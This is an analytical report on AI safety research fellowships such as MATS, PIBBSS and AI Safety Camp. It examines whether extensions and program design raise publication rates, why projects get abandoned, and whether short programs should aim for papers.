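In all four cohorts where the tracker allows a comparison, fellows with an extension were more likely to publish than those without. The overall gap is 15 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In the Summer 2024 cohort, fellows with an extension had a median of three publications, compared with one for the others.

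Pooling the cohorts makes the gap look smaller. Summer 2025 fellows had the least time to publish, and they make up 42% of the extended group but only 18% of the other group. Weighting each cohort by its total size, with the same weights in both groups, gives rates of 77% for the extended group and 58% for the other, a gap of 19 points.

Neither number measures the effect of an extension, because MATS mainly gives extensions to fellows whose mentors endorse their work, and mentors presumably prefer projects that are going well. This selection alone could produce almost exactly the gap in the tracker. Suppose that 60 of 100 fellows have strong projects with an 80% chance of publication, the other 40 have weak projects with a 50% chance, and an extension changes neither chance. If mentors endorse 50 of the strong projects and 10 of the weak ones, 45 of the 60 extended fellows would publish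 (75%), as would 23 of the 40 without extensions (58%).

In the Summer 2025 cohort, comparing extended fellows with the rest may almost entirely mean comparing applicants MATS accepted for the extension with applicants it turned down. If MATS accepted its usual 80% or so of extension applicants, the 75 extended fellows came from about 94 applicants, and MATS turned down about 19. Only about two of the 96 fellows in the tracker would then not have applied.

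More people left by choice in earlier cohorts. A fellow who takes a job at a company may have less freedom to publish, and a doctoral student may have to return to a thesis on another topic. MATS also stays in touch with extended fellows longer, so its staff may be more likely to hear about their papers.

The extra time probably explains some of the gap. Fellows told MATS in 2024 that they were far from publishable results after 10 weeks, and it would be surprising if several more months of paid research had never helped anyone finish. The tracker doesn't show which papers fellows would have finished anyway, perhaps during a PhD or on weekends.

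The effect of extensions may also have changed. Only about half of the tracked Winter 2023-24 fellows had an extension, compared with 78% of those from Summer 2025, and extensions have become longer since 2024. Some Summer 2025 fellows may still have been on extension when their publications were counted, so that group's 63% publication rate could rise.

### Who answers a survey

MATS's 2025 alumni survey also asked about publications, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* matches 106 respondents to their application records. The table compares their answers with the tracker.

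| Latest phase | Survey, 2025 | Tracker, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 100% of 6 | 54% of 26 |
| 5.1 | 100% of 4 | 76% of 25 |
| 6.0 | 64% of 11 | 62% of 42 |
| 6.1 | 83% of 12 | 94% of 33 |
| 7.0 | 70% of 10 | 70% of 27 |
| 7.1 | 75% of 20 | 80% of 46 |
| 8.0 | 40% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| 8.1 | 33% of 18 | 63% of 75 |

In the 5.0 group, all six people who answered the voluntary survey had published, but the tracker has publications for only 14 of the group's 26 people. A random six of the 26 would have only a 1.3% chance of all being among those 14. Extra time can't explain the difference either, because the survey came more than half a year before the tracker count. Most likely, people who had published were more willing to answer (response bias). If all six respondents are among the tracker's 14, only eight of the other 20 (40%) had published.

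A looser definition could explain part of the difference, since respondents decided for themselves what to report as a publication.

For most of the later groups, though, the survey rate is about the same as the tracker's or lower. The Summer 2025 fellows had barely finished the main phase when MATS sent the survey, so many of them would have published between the two counts. The analysis also counts missing answers as "no", which lowers the survey rates. Response bias may still raise the survey rates in these groups, but the early survey date and the missing answers lower them, so the two rates could match by chance.

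Unlike the tracker figures, the survey results cover top-tier conference papers separately. Across all groups, including 10 people from an older cohort, about 64% of respondents reported a publication of some kind and 33% reported a top-tier conference paper. So roughly half of the published respondents had a top-tier paper. That share is probably too high for alumni in general, and some respondents may have counted workshop papers.

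### What applications and research plans predict

If MATS admits people who would have published anyway, its publication rate partly measures its admissions process. The analysis addresses a related question by testing whether information from fellows' applications can predict who publishes later.

It measures the predictions by their AUC, which is the chance that a model gave a higher score to a random fellow who published than to a random fellow who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The models for four cohorts had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78, so they ranked about three in four of these pairs correctly.

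These results are weaker than they look because they are in-sample: the analyst tested each model on the same people used to build it. A model can fit accidents of that group, such as two successful fellows happening to have low coding scores, which makes it look more predictive than it is. The risk is greatest in small groups. The Summer 2025 model had about seven inputs and only 21 people, and a model of that size could easily reach 0.78 on random data. The analyst acknowledges that the results would be worse on new people. The models for cohorts 6, 7 and 8 also leave out everyone who had an extension, which was most of the fellows in the last two cohorts.

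The strongest input in the two most recent models was a reviewer's rating of the applicant's earlier publications. This makes sense, because someone who has already published knows how to finish a paper and may have co-authors to help. But if the tracker includes some papers from before MATS, the models are partly predicting papers that the reviewer had already seen.

Applications don't predict mentors' opinions very well either. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a page on the same website, reports that application data account for 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings of Winter 2024-25 fellows, 34% for Summer 2025 and 26% for Winter 2026. The page's summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which is true only of the first cohort. A coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Mentor fit and project choice, which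 both come after the application, probably explain much of the remaining variation.

Selection could still be important. MATS turns down the great majority of applicants, so the people who get in are already similar in many ways. Someone reading their applications could therefore learn little about which fellows will publish, but a lot about how fellows differ from the average applicant. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most in a professional basketball league because nearly everyone in it is tall.

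Grades on the research plans that fellows write halfway through the program are even less related to publication. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, also on that website, compares these grades with later papers. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that better plans always went with publication, the correlations were +0.08 for Winter 2024-25, −0.03 for Summer 2025 and +0.04 for Winter 2026. With 76 to 100 people per cohort, none of these is distinguishable from zero. The page calls them "generally positive", which overstates them.

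The grades also correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, and the correlation fell from +0.23 to +0.06 over the same three cohorts. Graders and mentors may look for different things. A plan can earn a high grade for explaining how a project would reduce danger from AI, which doesn't make the experiment any more likely to work. The author suggests keeping the plan because it makes fellows think ahead, but not using its grade to judge how well they did. The result for Winter 2026 means very little because so few fellows had had time to publish.

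The plan grades also make it less likely that the extension gap exists because MATS picks the best plans. If selection produced the gap, it more likely did so through mentors' opinions of the projects and fellows' decisions to apply.

### Would the papers have existed anyway?

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Ten percent said the program brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it made the quality "much higher".

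The 78% can't refer to all 72 people who took the survey, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published anything. It probably refers to those who had a publication and answered the question, which would be about 38 people if all 49 answered. It also combines two very different answers. Someone who thinks a paper would probably not exist without MATS gives the program most of the credit, while "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance that it wouldn't exist. MATS doesn't say how many people chose each answer.

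Even careful respondents would find the question hard, because they have to imagine a year in which MATS rejected them, including what job they would have taken and whether another program would have accepted them. Many also feel grateful to the program, which could influence their answers.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programs, including MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. She also cites the 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without help.

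This is a reasonable suspicion, but motivated people may still lack a mentor and money for computing power. Without a mentor, someone who would have worked for free might have spent the year on a question that an experienced researcher could have told them was settled.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have got there otherwise. He added that MATS is working on an updated analysis of its impact. If he is right about the goal, the measured effect depends heavily on when papers are counted. If MATS only made each paper appear a year earlier, an accurate comparison would show a large effect after one year and almost none after five.

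### A study that could answer the question

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected. These applicants should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference in what they later publish would probably come from the program. She cites one researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, many of which later changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. If ratings are that uncertain, the order of applicants near the cutoff is largely luck, as the design requires.

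A program could make this comparison without enrolling anyone in an experiment, by using old applications, subject to privacy rules, and looking up papers in public records. It would need to search for both groups' papers in the same way, since the existing tracker covers only fellows. Ideally, the people counting the papers wouldn't know who had been a fellow, and the program would publish its definition of success before anyone saw the results. A sensible measure for this question would be the number of new papers at 6, 18 and 36 months after the admission decision, with preprints and main-conference papers counted separately.

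To measure the effect of MATS, the useful comparison is between the last person each stream accepted and the first one it put on the waiting list. For Summer 2026, an earlier cutoff score decided which 600 or so applicants to the empirical track could apply to individual streams. People just above that cutoff almost never got a place, so comparing them with people just below it wouldn't show the program's effect.

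Mentors make those choices, and they don't always follow a score. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of research fellowships, explains that the simplest version of the design works when a funder makes most awards in order of score. Researchers can adjust for a few exceptions near the cutoff, but the comparison becomes unreliable if the funder often skips people for reasons other than their score. MATS would therefore have to use each stream's original ranking, including people who later got in from the waiting list.

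The study would also need several cohorts. Even a simple comparison needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between publication rates of 60% and 45%, and a regression discontinuity needs more. MATS put about 63 people on the waiting list for Summer 2026, so it would take about three cohorts to reach 170. About 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a very large effect, such as 60% against 30%.

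Funders of early-career scientists have allowed studies like this, and the results should make programs cautious about claiming credit for papers. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied 814 finalists for grants from the UK's Medical Research Council, about half of whom had won. The researchers gave more weight to unsuccessful applicants who resembled the winners in age, past funding, earlier publications and other respects. Winners later raised considerably more research money, but there was no statistically significant difference in how much the two groups published. Women who won received more citations than similar women who didn't.

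The result is more striking because the study left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere. They were probably among the strongest in that group, so removing them should have made the successful applicants look better by comparison.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* similarly found that young medical researchers in Russia who won grants did not increase their output more than unsuccessful applicants did. The paper attributes the apparent effect of similar grants in other countries to "maturation", the tendency of young scientists who already publish to often go on to publish more, with or without a grant. The same pattern should appear in a program that admits people partly for their publication record.

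These grants went to people who already had research training, so the results may not apply to newcomers, and a first mentor could easily matter more than a first grant.

Rejection can also change what people do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which people just above the cutoff later raised more than twice as much money as those just below it, partly because the losers stopped applying. If rejected MATS applicants give up on research, some of the publication gap between them and participants would come from discouragement rather than from missing the training. But in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, scientists who narrowly missed a US government health grant later outperformed those who narrowly won, despite receiving about $290,000 less from the same funder in the first five years.

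Other rejected applicants will join LASR Labs or another program, so the study would measure what MATS adds over a person's next-best option. An applicant choosing between offers would want to know this, but a funder deciding whether such programs should exist would want to know what mentorship adds over having none.

The design also provides little information about the strongest applicants, who are far above the line. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's proposal, someone who works with ML4Good objected that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three people in a group of 15, because they are likely to have more impact than the rest combined. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another commenter, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a role in AI safety without a program. None of them offered data on this. A lottery among all well-qualified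 applicants could provide some, but Kidd argues that it would waste the time of volunteer mentors, who want to choose their own fellows, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months.

MATS could use the same approach to measure the effect of an extension, by comparing fellows who narrowly got one with those who narrowly didn't. This would take longer because MATS turns down only about 19 fellows per cohort. Detecting a true difference of 15 points with a simple comparison would take five or six cohorts, or about two years on the current schedule.

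## Why do some projects stop when the cohort ends?

An abandoned project is one whose team stopped before answering its question, and that nobody intends to resume or take over. Many fellows have no paper for other reasons. Someone who only searches for publications could mistake any of these five outcomes for abandonment:

| Outcome | What has happened | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
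| In progress | Someone is still doing the research or writing | Who is working on it, and how recently |
| Rejected and not resubmitted | The team finished a paper, a conference turned it down and the authors gave up | Where the team submitted it |
| Negative result left unwritten | The team found that the idea doesn't work but never wrote it up | What the team found |
| Kept private | The team finished but showed the results to only a few people | Whether a private report exists |
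| Handed over | Other people are continuing the work, perhaps under a new title | Who has it now |

A project can go for years without making its results public. At the first AI Safety Camp, in early 2018, one team began studying learning systems in situations where the outcome depends on a prediction of their behavior. The paper came out in December 2020, and NeurIPS accepted it for a spotlight presentation in 2021. In 2019, the project could easily have looked abandoned. A team at a later camp surveyed researchers about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. It posted about the survey online but shared the full results only with other researchers because it worried about bad publicity.

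### Why subtraction doesn't work

A program's publication rate doesn't show how many fellows abandoned their work. As of May 2026, 59% of MATS's Summer 2025 fellows had a publication listed in the tracker. Counting the other 41% as abandoned could give too high a figure, because they could include people in all five situations above. It could also give too low a figure, because it leaves out any project that a fellow dropped before publishing something else.

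Suppose 10 fellows start with one project each, and two of them drop theirs and begin another. Six fellows, including those two, publish. Of the other four, two are waiting for reviews, one has handed the project to a colleague and one has stopped. Counting every fellow who hasn't published as having abandoned a project gives a rate of 40%, but the fellows abandoned three of their 12 projects, or 25%.

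MATS, Anthropic, LASR Labs, SPAR, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp don't seem to report what share of their projects are abandoned. MATS says nobody dropped out of its 2024 extension, but a fellow can stay to the end and still abandon a project. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned, mentions dozens of completed projects but not how many teams started one.

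### The missing output of PIBBSS 2022

PIBBSS's first fellowship, in the summer of 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The organizers thought at least six to 10 fellows had made interesting progress in 12 weeks. But they also concluded that too little of it had become something other people could read, and called this perhaps the main thing to improve.

When a reader asked why there were so few links to the research, the organizers said that some teams had submitted manuscripts, others were continuing and wanted more mature results first, and some had concerns about publishing hazardous information. They said other projects mainly served to inform the mentor's own research and might never have a public output. None of these reasons means that a project was abandoned, but the organizers didn't say how many projects each one covered.

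They also suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for something like a paper when a forum post would have been quicker. As a result, less work appeared during the fellowship, and other researchers had to wait longer to criticize or build on it.

PIBBSS changed the program the following year. The 18 fellows of 2023 submitted reports at the start, middle and end, each covering the goal, the plan, progress so far and ways the project might fail (Nora and Dusan, 2024, *Retrospective*). The fellowship finished with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The organizers believe the reports increased the amount and quality of the research that others could read.

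The reports plausibly increased output, but the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average and spent six weeks working together in Prague. Either change could have increased output without the reports. The reports also didn't guarantee a result, since the public list marks at least one project "no written work submitted".

### Tracing one edition of AI Safety Camp

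AI Safety Camp publishes its planned projects and, later, a list of their outputs, so outsiders can compare the two. For its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025, AI Safety Camp (2024) announced 32 projects. The later list has 27, of which 26 match the announcement and one is new. The table sorts all 33 by the most formal output AI Safety Camp lists for each.

| Most formal output listed | Projects |
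|---|---|
| A paper or survey article | 4 |
| A post, report, code, slides, website or similar | 20 |
| Only a short talk | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 |
| Announced, but missing from the list | 6 |

The 20 projects in the second row range widely, from a series of LessWrong posts to a form for people interested in a future course. The one project with nothing listed was a campaign that did hand out flyers in San Francisco.

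The list also misses some papers. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) has the same title as one team's project and appeared in June, about two months after the camp, but the team's entry has only a talk and five unlabeled links.

Two of the six missing projects also seem to have led to papers. One proposed a market in which AI agents inspect information before buying it, to help people judge answers from systems with more knowledge than they have. The project's leader co-wrote a workshop paper on the same idea a year after the camp. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) also presents a working version of the software.

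The other missing project planned to review existing tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy, and then build better ones. Its leader is the first author of *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), which reviews existing tests but doesn't introduce a new one. The paper found that none of the tests it reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy. It doesn't mention the camp, so only its first author and topic link it to the project.

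Including these three, at least seven of the 33 projects (21%) appear to have led to a paper, compared with four (12%) on the camp's list. An eighth probably did too, because its team's entry reads like a paper's abstract. The other four missing projects may have stopped early, failed to attract a team or not sent in their results.

Even a team that produces a paper may not have answered its original question. One of the four listed papers came from a leader who had planned to study whether descriptions of flaws in a model's training signal teach the model to exploit them. His team instead tested whether larger models revise their beliefs more consistently with the rules of probability. Another team set out to study safety across languages but wrote a survey of methods for reading and editing concepts inside a model. Both teams apparently dropped or greatly changed the question they had advertised.

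Strong results can also go unpublished. One of the two teams with only a talk had compared ways to stop a system from pursuing an imperfect goal too aggressively. The team's methods beat the standard one in both settings it tried. If the team never wrote up the results, other researchers would have little chance to check them.

### What makes teams stop

The best-supported explanation for unfinished work is that the research question was too large for the main phase. Many MATS fellows had this problem in 2024, as did several camp projects. One team planned to prove mathematically that fully autonomous AI could not be kept safe, and then write one or more papers. By the end, it had produced a poster and described its work as a "first, exploratory step". The 23-person team studying how models handle differential equations published an interim report and said it would continue. These projects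 were unfinished when the camp ended, but the teams may have kept working on them.

The evidence for the other causes is mostly anecdotal.

**Lost funding or salary** probably ends some projects. A few MATS fellows were still without paid work months after the 2024 extension. In AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the organizers reported that their stipend fund was empty or nearly so. Neither source describes a project that stopped for this reason, and losing a stipend should matter less at a part-time camp where many people were never paid.

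**A new job** could end a project, though no documented case from these programs shows this. The nearest evidence comes from AI Safety Camp, where an organizer explained that nobody may join two teams because people who had done so usually ran out of time and dropped one. Each project asked for only about 10 hours a week, so a full-time job could easily have the same effect. A program that places its fellows in jobs quickly could therefore end up with more unfinished papers than one whose fellows are still looking for work.

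**Less mentor time.** MATS fellows warned their successors to plan for absent mentors, but didn't say any project had ended because a mentor was absent. Experienced researchers may do well without a mentor. A handful of the 2023 PIBBSS fellows had none, and Nora and Dusan think this worked, though they set a high bar for allowing it. The 2022 fellows with little research experience had a harder time and needed more structure, so losing a mentor would probably be harder for them. After the camp ended, one mentor kept meeting two members of his team, and two members became co-authors on his paper.

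Projects can stop when teammates disperse. A 10-person team on how models represent concepts had one group in the US and another in Europe, and the US group worked mainly on individual projects. The camp's list describes three of these but links to a written summary of only one. The others may have faded when the weekly meetings stopped, or the results may have been published elsewhere. But after an earlier camp, three of the four members of a team on goal-directed behavior kept working together and published a series of posts.

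**A similar paper can appear first.** This happened to a camp team that was trying to detect deception with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team submitted about six weeks of work to a workshop in mid-February 2025. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, had a paper with similar findings at about the same time. The team continued for another two months, comparing types of probe and trying to steer models with what it had found, and then won a grant of computing time. A rival paper therefore doesn't have to end a project, though one case can't show how other teams react.

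### Who pays for an unfinished project

When a project stops, the most obvious loss is that the fellow has no public result to show an employer or a PhD program. They can still describe what they did. In Arb Research's survey, 14 of 20 camp participants had listed their project on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or job. Only about a tenth of all participants answered, so these may have been the people with the most to list.

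Mentors lose time they could have spent on their own research, but they may still learn something from an unpublished project. Of the 10 mentors who answered the 2022 PIBBSS survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, even though its organizers were disappointed with its output.

Other researchers may lose time without knowing it. MATS describes a group of fellows who started extending a former fellow's research before they were in touch with that person. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks. If two full-time fellows each lost three weeks, that would be 240 hours, or 30% of their combined time in a 10-week main phase.

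The earlier work in that case may well have been finished. The later fellows knew enough to build on it but still lost weeks, presumably because its author hadn't written everything down. Later groups probably lose more time when a team stops without writing anything, because they may not find out that anyone has tried.

### When stopping is the right choice

Some projects should stop because the fellow's remaining time is better spent on another idea. Suppose a former fellow can spare 10 hours a week for 15 weeks, and finishing a weak paper would take all 150 hours. If the paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each conference, the fellow would probably do better to spend 10 hours recording what went wrong and the other 140 on a better idea, however many months have already gone into the first one.

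The two camp teams that changed their questions may be examples of this. If they had kept to their original plans, they might have finished with nothing. Publishing can also be the wrong goal for a result that would help someone misuse AI.

A program might not see an unfinished project as much of a loss. Arb Research argues that the camp's largest contribution is bringing new researchers into AI safety. Among 101 participants in three earlier camps, it identified eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. That count relies on judgments about what people would otherwise have done, and one of Arb's co-founders is an alumnus who called the camp pivotal to his own career. Still, someone can learn from a failed project whether they enjoy research.

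These reasons can justify giving up on a project, but not doing so without reporting what went wrong, because the next group could then repeat the mistake.

### What could help

Before the cohort ends, the team could agree on one person who will decide whether to continue, answer questions and reply to reviewers. It could also set a date after which anyone else may take over. The camp already does part of this by naming a leader for each project, and it published every team's contact details for its ninth edition. Naming an owner takes almost no effort, but an owner with a new full-time job may not reply, so the written material still matters.

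A public write-up of a page or two could cover the question, what the team tried, what happened and why the project stopped. PIBBSS's final reports already contain much of this, so a fellow could publish one after removing anything sensitive. Program lists are often shorter. MATS (2025) gives the fellow, the mentor and a brief description for its Summer 2025 projects, and some descriptions state the question but no result. A reader could learn whom to contact, but not which experiments had failed. A list like this might still have prevented the missed connection if the later fellows had thought to look.

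One camp team wrote a template for Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research. Sakana's official code collection now includes the template, so people can find it without knowing that the camp exists. Most research code won't end up anywhere so easy to find, and it is of limited use without instructions and the settings used to produce each result. Teams that study attacks on AI systems may also have good reason to withhold some of their code.

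A **handover file** is a more detailed record for whoever continues the work. It would contain the data, failed experiments, unfinished drafts, the next step and an agreement about authorship. One camp team was studying the part of a model's activity that a common interpretability tool fails to capture. It got stuck while training a second tool, so it wrote down a specific experiment for someone else to try. A few paragraphs like that could save a successor weeks. MATS has considered better ways to track past projects but thinks it would be hard to connect people across whole cohorts. It also expects mentors to point fellows to relevant work.

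**Small completion grants.** Projects that continued after AI Safety Camp raised about $600,000 in total, according to Arb Research, and the median funded project first received $20,000. That would support one person for 12.5 weeks at MATS's current main-phase stipend. At that rate, five weeks to finish a paper would cost $8,000, plus computing. Arb doesn't compare these projects with similar ones that got no money, so the figures show that small grants are available but not that they keep projects going.

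The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the usual funders of MATS extensions in 2024, is closing. Its parent organization is replacing it with a new fund for work on transformative AI.

A grant is most likely to help when a team has a draft, a short list of remaining experiments and someone free to do them. It won't help much if the only person who understands the project has started a demanding job. It could also keep a weak project going for too long. A funder that can't afford to support every suitable applicant could choose among them by lottery and check a year later which projects had produced a paper or a public write-up.

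## Should a short program aim for a paper?

A paper is a good default goal for an experimental project, but not every fellow should have to write one. Aiming for a paper gives a newcomer a reason to finish an argument and show it to strangers, but it also takes weeks that some fellows could spend on more useful work. AI safety employers also look for several things that a paper doesn't show.

### The case for a paper

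A fellow writing a paper has to state the claim exactly, compare it with earlier work and explain why a simpler account of the results is wrong, whereas in a talk they can move quickly past a weak step. Writing often exposes a missing experiment, and a fellow who starts writing early enough has time to run it.

Submitting a paper also brings criticism from people with no stake in the project. The mentor usually helped choose the question, and the other fellows are often friends by the end. A conference reviewer may know little about AI safety and ask why the result matters, which is a useful question to answer.

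A paper probably helps people without connections the most. A famous mentor's reference is valuable mainly to employers who know the mentor, while anyone can read a paper and see whose name comes first. For a fellow from a little-known university, a paper may be the only evidence of ability that a stranger can check.

Many fellows feel they lack this evidence. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 75% of fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle at the end of the program, a higher share than at the start. The share was over 60% at the end of the following winter's program, and publication record was the most common obstacle both times.

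The surveys came too early to show whether the program had helped, since hardly anyone could have had a paper accepted by then. The summer increase may also mean that fellows had learned how much papers matter, one of the explanations Rocket, Gil and colleagues suggest. Fellows described what they thought stood in their way, which may differ from what employers want.

### How employers weigh papers

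The best evidence that an acceptance changes careers concerns moves to large technology companies. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar reviewer ratings, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, the groups most like fellows.

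So for every 100 authors with similar papers, acceptance led roughly three to seven more to join one of these companies. That is a real advantage, but most people's careers would have gone the same way without acceptance. The comparison can't show what someone gains by writing a paper, because the rejected authors had written papers too.

The companies were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so the result may not apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or safety nonprofits. The conferences have also grown a lot since 2020, so a single acceptance may impress employers less now.

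AI safety employers seem to trust references more than papers. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from interviews "or even publications". These organizations have few senior people to supervise new staff, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm.

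Employers also told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A paper written with a mentor and three teammates doesn't show the difference either. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Teichman recommends that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research judgment, speed, communication and independence.

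His findings are impressions from interviews, and MATS has a stake in them because much of what it offers is access to respected mentors. But other surveys also suggest that employers are flexible about the form of the evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations strongly encouraged applicants to make their work public through projects, posts, videos and useful tools. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a strong track record as either years of experience or "a few impressive projects". A paper or a tool that people use would count in both cases.

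MATS mentors didn't seem to think a paper was enough to get a job at a leading AI company either. Of the 56 fellows they assessed in Winter 2023-24, they thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but only 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. So they thought at least 20 fellows could write such a paper but were unlikely to get such an offer.

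A fellow rarely has to choose between a paper and a reference, though. Mentors learn a lot about someone from how they deal with a failed experiment or a harsh comment on a draft.

### What PhD programs look for

Evidence about PhD admissions is thinner, and much of it comes from individual professors. A computer science professor at UC San Diego writes in *Advice to Prospective Students* that an application can stand out if, for example, the applicant has published in his area or worked with one of his collaborators. Another, at Harvard, writes in *For Prospective PhD Students* that he looks for people who can think like a researcher and judges them against the opportunities they had. He might therefore expect more from a fellow who had three months of full-time mentorship than from someone who had none.

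PhD admissions are unusually competitive in AI. Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a professor's personal guide from 2021, warns that AI professors can be as selective as professors in other areas at a more prestigious university. A paper probably matters more for AI applicants than for applicants in most subjects. In astronomy, by contrast, *AAS Graduate Admissions Task Force* (2025) found that 83% of PhD programs said most admitted students had no peer-reviewed paper, while 97% considered recommendation letters important.

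A conference acceptance may also come too late to help with an application. US applications are due late in the year before the degree starts, so a fellow who finishes in August and submits to ICLR will often apply before hearing the decision. With planning, the fellow can have a preprint and a letter from the mentor ready in time to include.

A finished project can also help someone get into another mentorship program. One MATS mentor asks for at least one completed safety-related project with a first-author contribution (MATS, *Maksym Andriushchenko*). Anthropic doesn't ask for published papers, so this kind of requirement isn't universal.

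### The case against a paper

A deadline gives fellows a reason to choose questions they can answer quickly. Suppose one question has a 70% chance of leading to a paper and its answer would be worth one unit of progress, while another has a 20% chance and its answer would be worth 10. A fellow who wants a paper should choose the first question, even though the second would be more useful in expectation (2 units, compared with 0.7).

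The same fellow may also be reluctant to change direction in week 6, when a disappointing project with half a draft looks safer than a better idea with no results. Dropping a weak project can be the right decision, but it looks like a failure if the program judges everyone by whether they submit a paper.

The most useful project is also not always the easiest to publish. A safety team may want a careful replication or a list of bugs in a popular test, while conference reviewers usually want something new. *How to do a PhD in AI Safety* advises students to work on important problems and avoid "academic incentive traps".

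These arguments are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. No program seems to have compared similar fellows with and without a paper as their goal. MATS staff thought that fellows in Winter 2023-24 had concentrated more on publishable projects and changed direction less than the previous cohort. If they were right, aiming for a paper may well keep people on one question, but that doesn't mean the abandoned alternatives would have been better. The PIBBSS organizers suspected that academic incentives had slowed their 2022 fellows, but this was also a judgment, made without a comparison group.

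Miserocchi and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence. Researchers who later joined top companies increased their AI publications more steeply before moving. Those researchers may have written more AI papers to attract an employer, but the companies may instead have chosen people who were already becoming more productive.

A good reply to the argument about expected value is that a newcomer can't reliably tell which question is worth 10 units, and an ambitious project with no agreed endpoint can easily produce nothing. Working toward a paper at least makes the fellow find out whether one claim is true. Aiming for a paper becomes more harmful as the deadline gets closer and the mentor has less freedom to change the question.

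### Are Anthropic fellows' projects about safety?

It can be hard to judge a project by its paper, as a dispute over the Anthropic Fellows Program shows. In an online discussion, a critic argued that two of the roughly six papers from one round were not mainly about AI safety.

The first, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason longer. It includes a test related to self-preservation, but the critic thought most of the paper had little to do with safety.

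The second, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presents a way to train models without labeled answers. The critic saw this mainly as making AI more capable, and according to the abstract, the method can improve the training of leading models. Its supporters pointed to tests of truthfulness and helpfulness. But according to the critic, the truthfulness test mostly measures whether a model knows the right answer when many people believe a wrong one. The other test consists almost entirely of harmless requests, so it can't show whether a model would refuse a harmful one.

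Supporters also described the method as a step toward supervising systems more capable than people. The critic objected that the method rewards consistent answers, and that a system with bad goals can also give consistent answers.

One person who replied didn't directly dispute the classification. They were comfortable with about a sixth of projects ending up outside safety and another sixth helping both safety and capabilities. They argued that research often doesn't end up where it was planned to, and that a few big successes can justify many projects that miss. They also said the inverse scaling work belonged to a long-running effort with strong links to safety. They thought fellows who had spent months on it and found something interesting should be able to publish, because otherwise the fellows would have nothing to show for their work and nobody would see the safety findings.

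The critic answered that applicants to a program advertised as AI safety would want to know this in advance. Otherwise, a fellow might have to decide after arriving whether to refuse a project.

The person who replied makes a good case for publishing the inverse scaling paper, since an unexpected weakness in reasoning models is worth knowing about whatever the original plan was. The case is weaker for a method that improves training, because a fellow's need for a paper doesn't justify releasing something that could increase risk. They also argue that the world invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety, so a little more capabilities research matters less. That may be true, but it only means the harm is smaller, and the same argument would excuse almost any single paper.

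Nobody in the discussion showed that pressure to publish had influenced either topic. The critic's request for clearer advertising is easier to settle, and newer descriptions of the program are broader. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said the program would "accelerate AI safety research". A later listing from the University of Chicago describes the aim as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", and some tracks now openly cover performance engineering. An applicant who wants to work only on safety should ask about the track and likely projects before accepting a place.

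### Which projects suit a paper?

LASR Labs builds its program around one paper per team. This format suits experimental questions that three or four people can divide up, such as whether a monitoring method still works on a new model. LASR Labs recommends its program to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year and like being accountable to a group.

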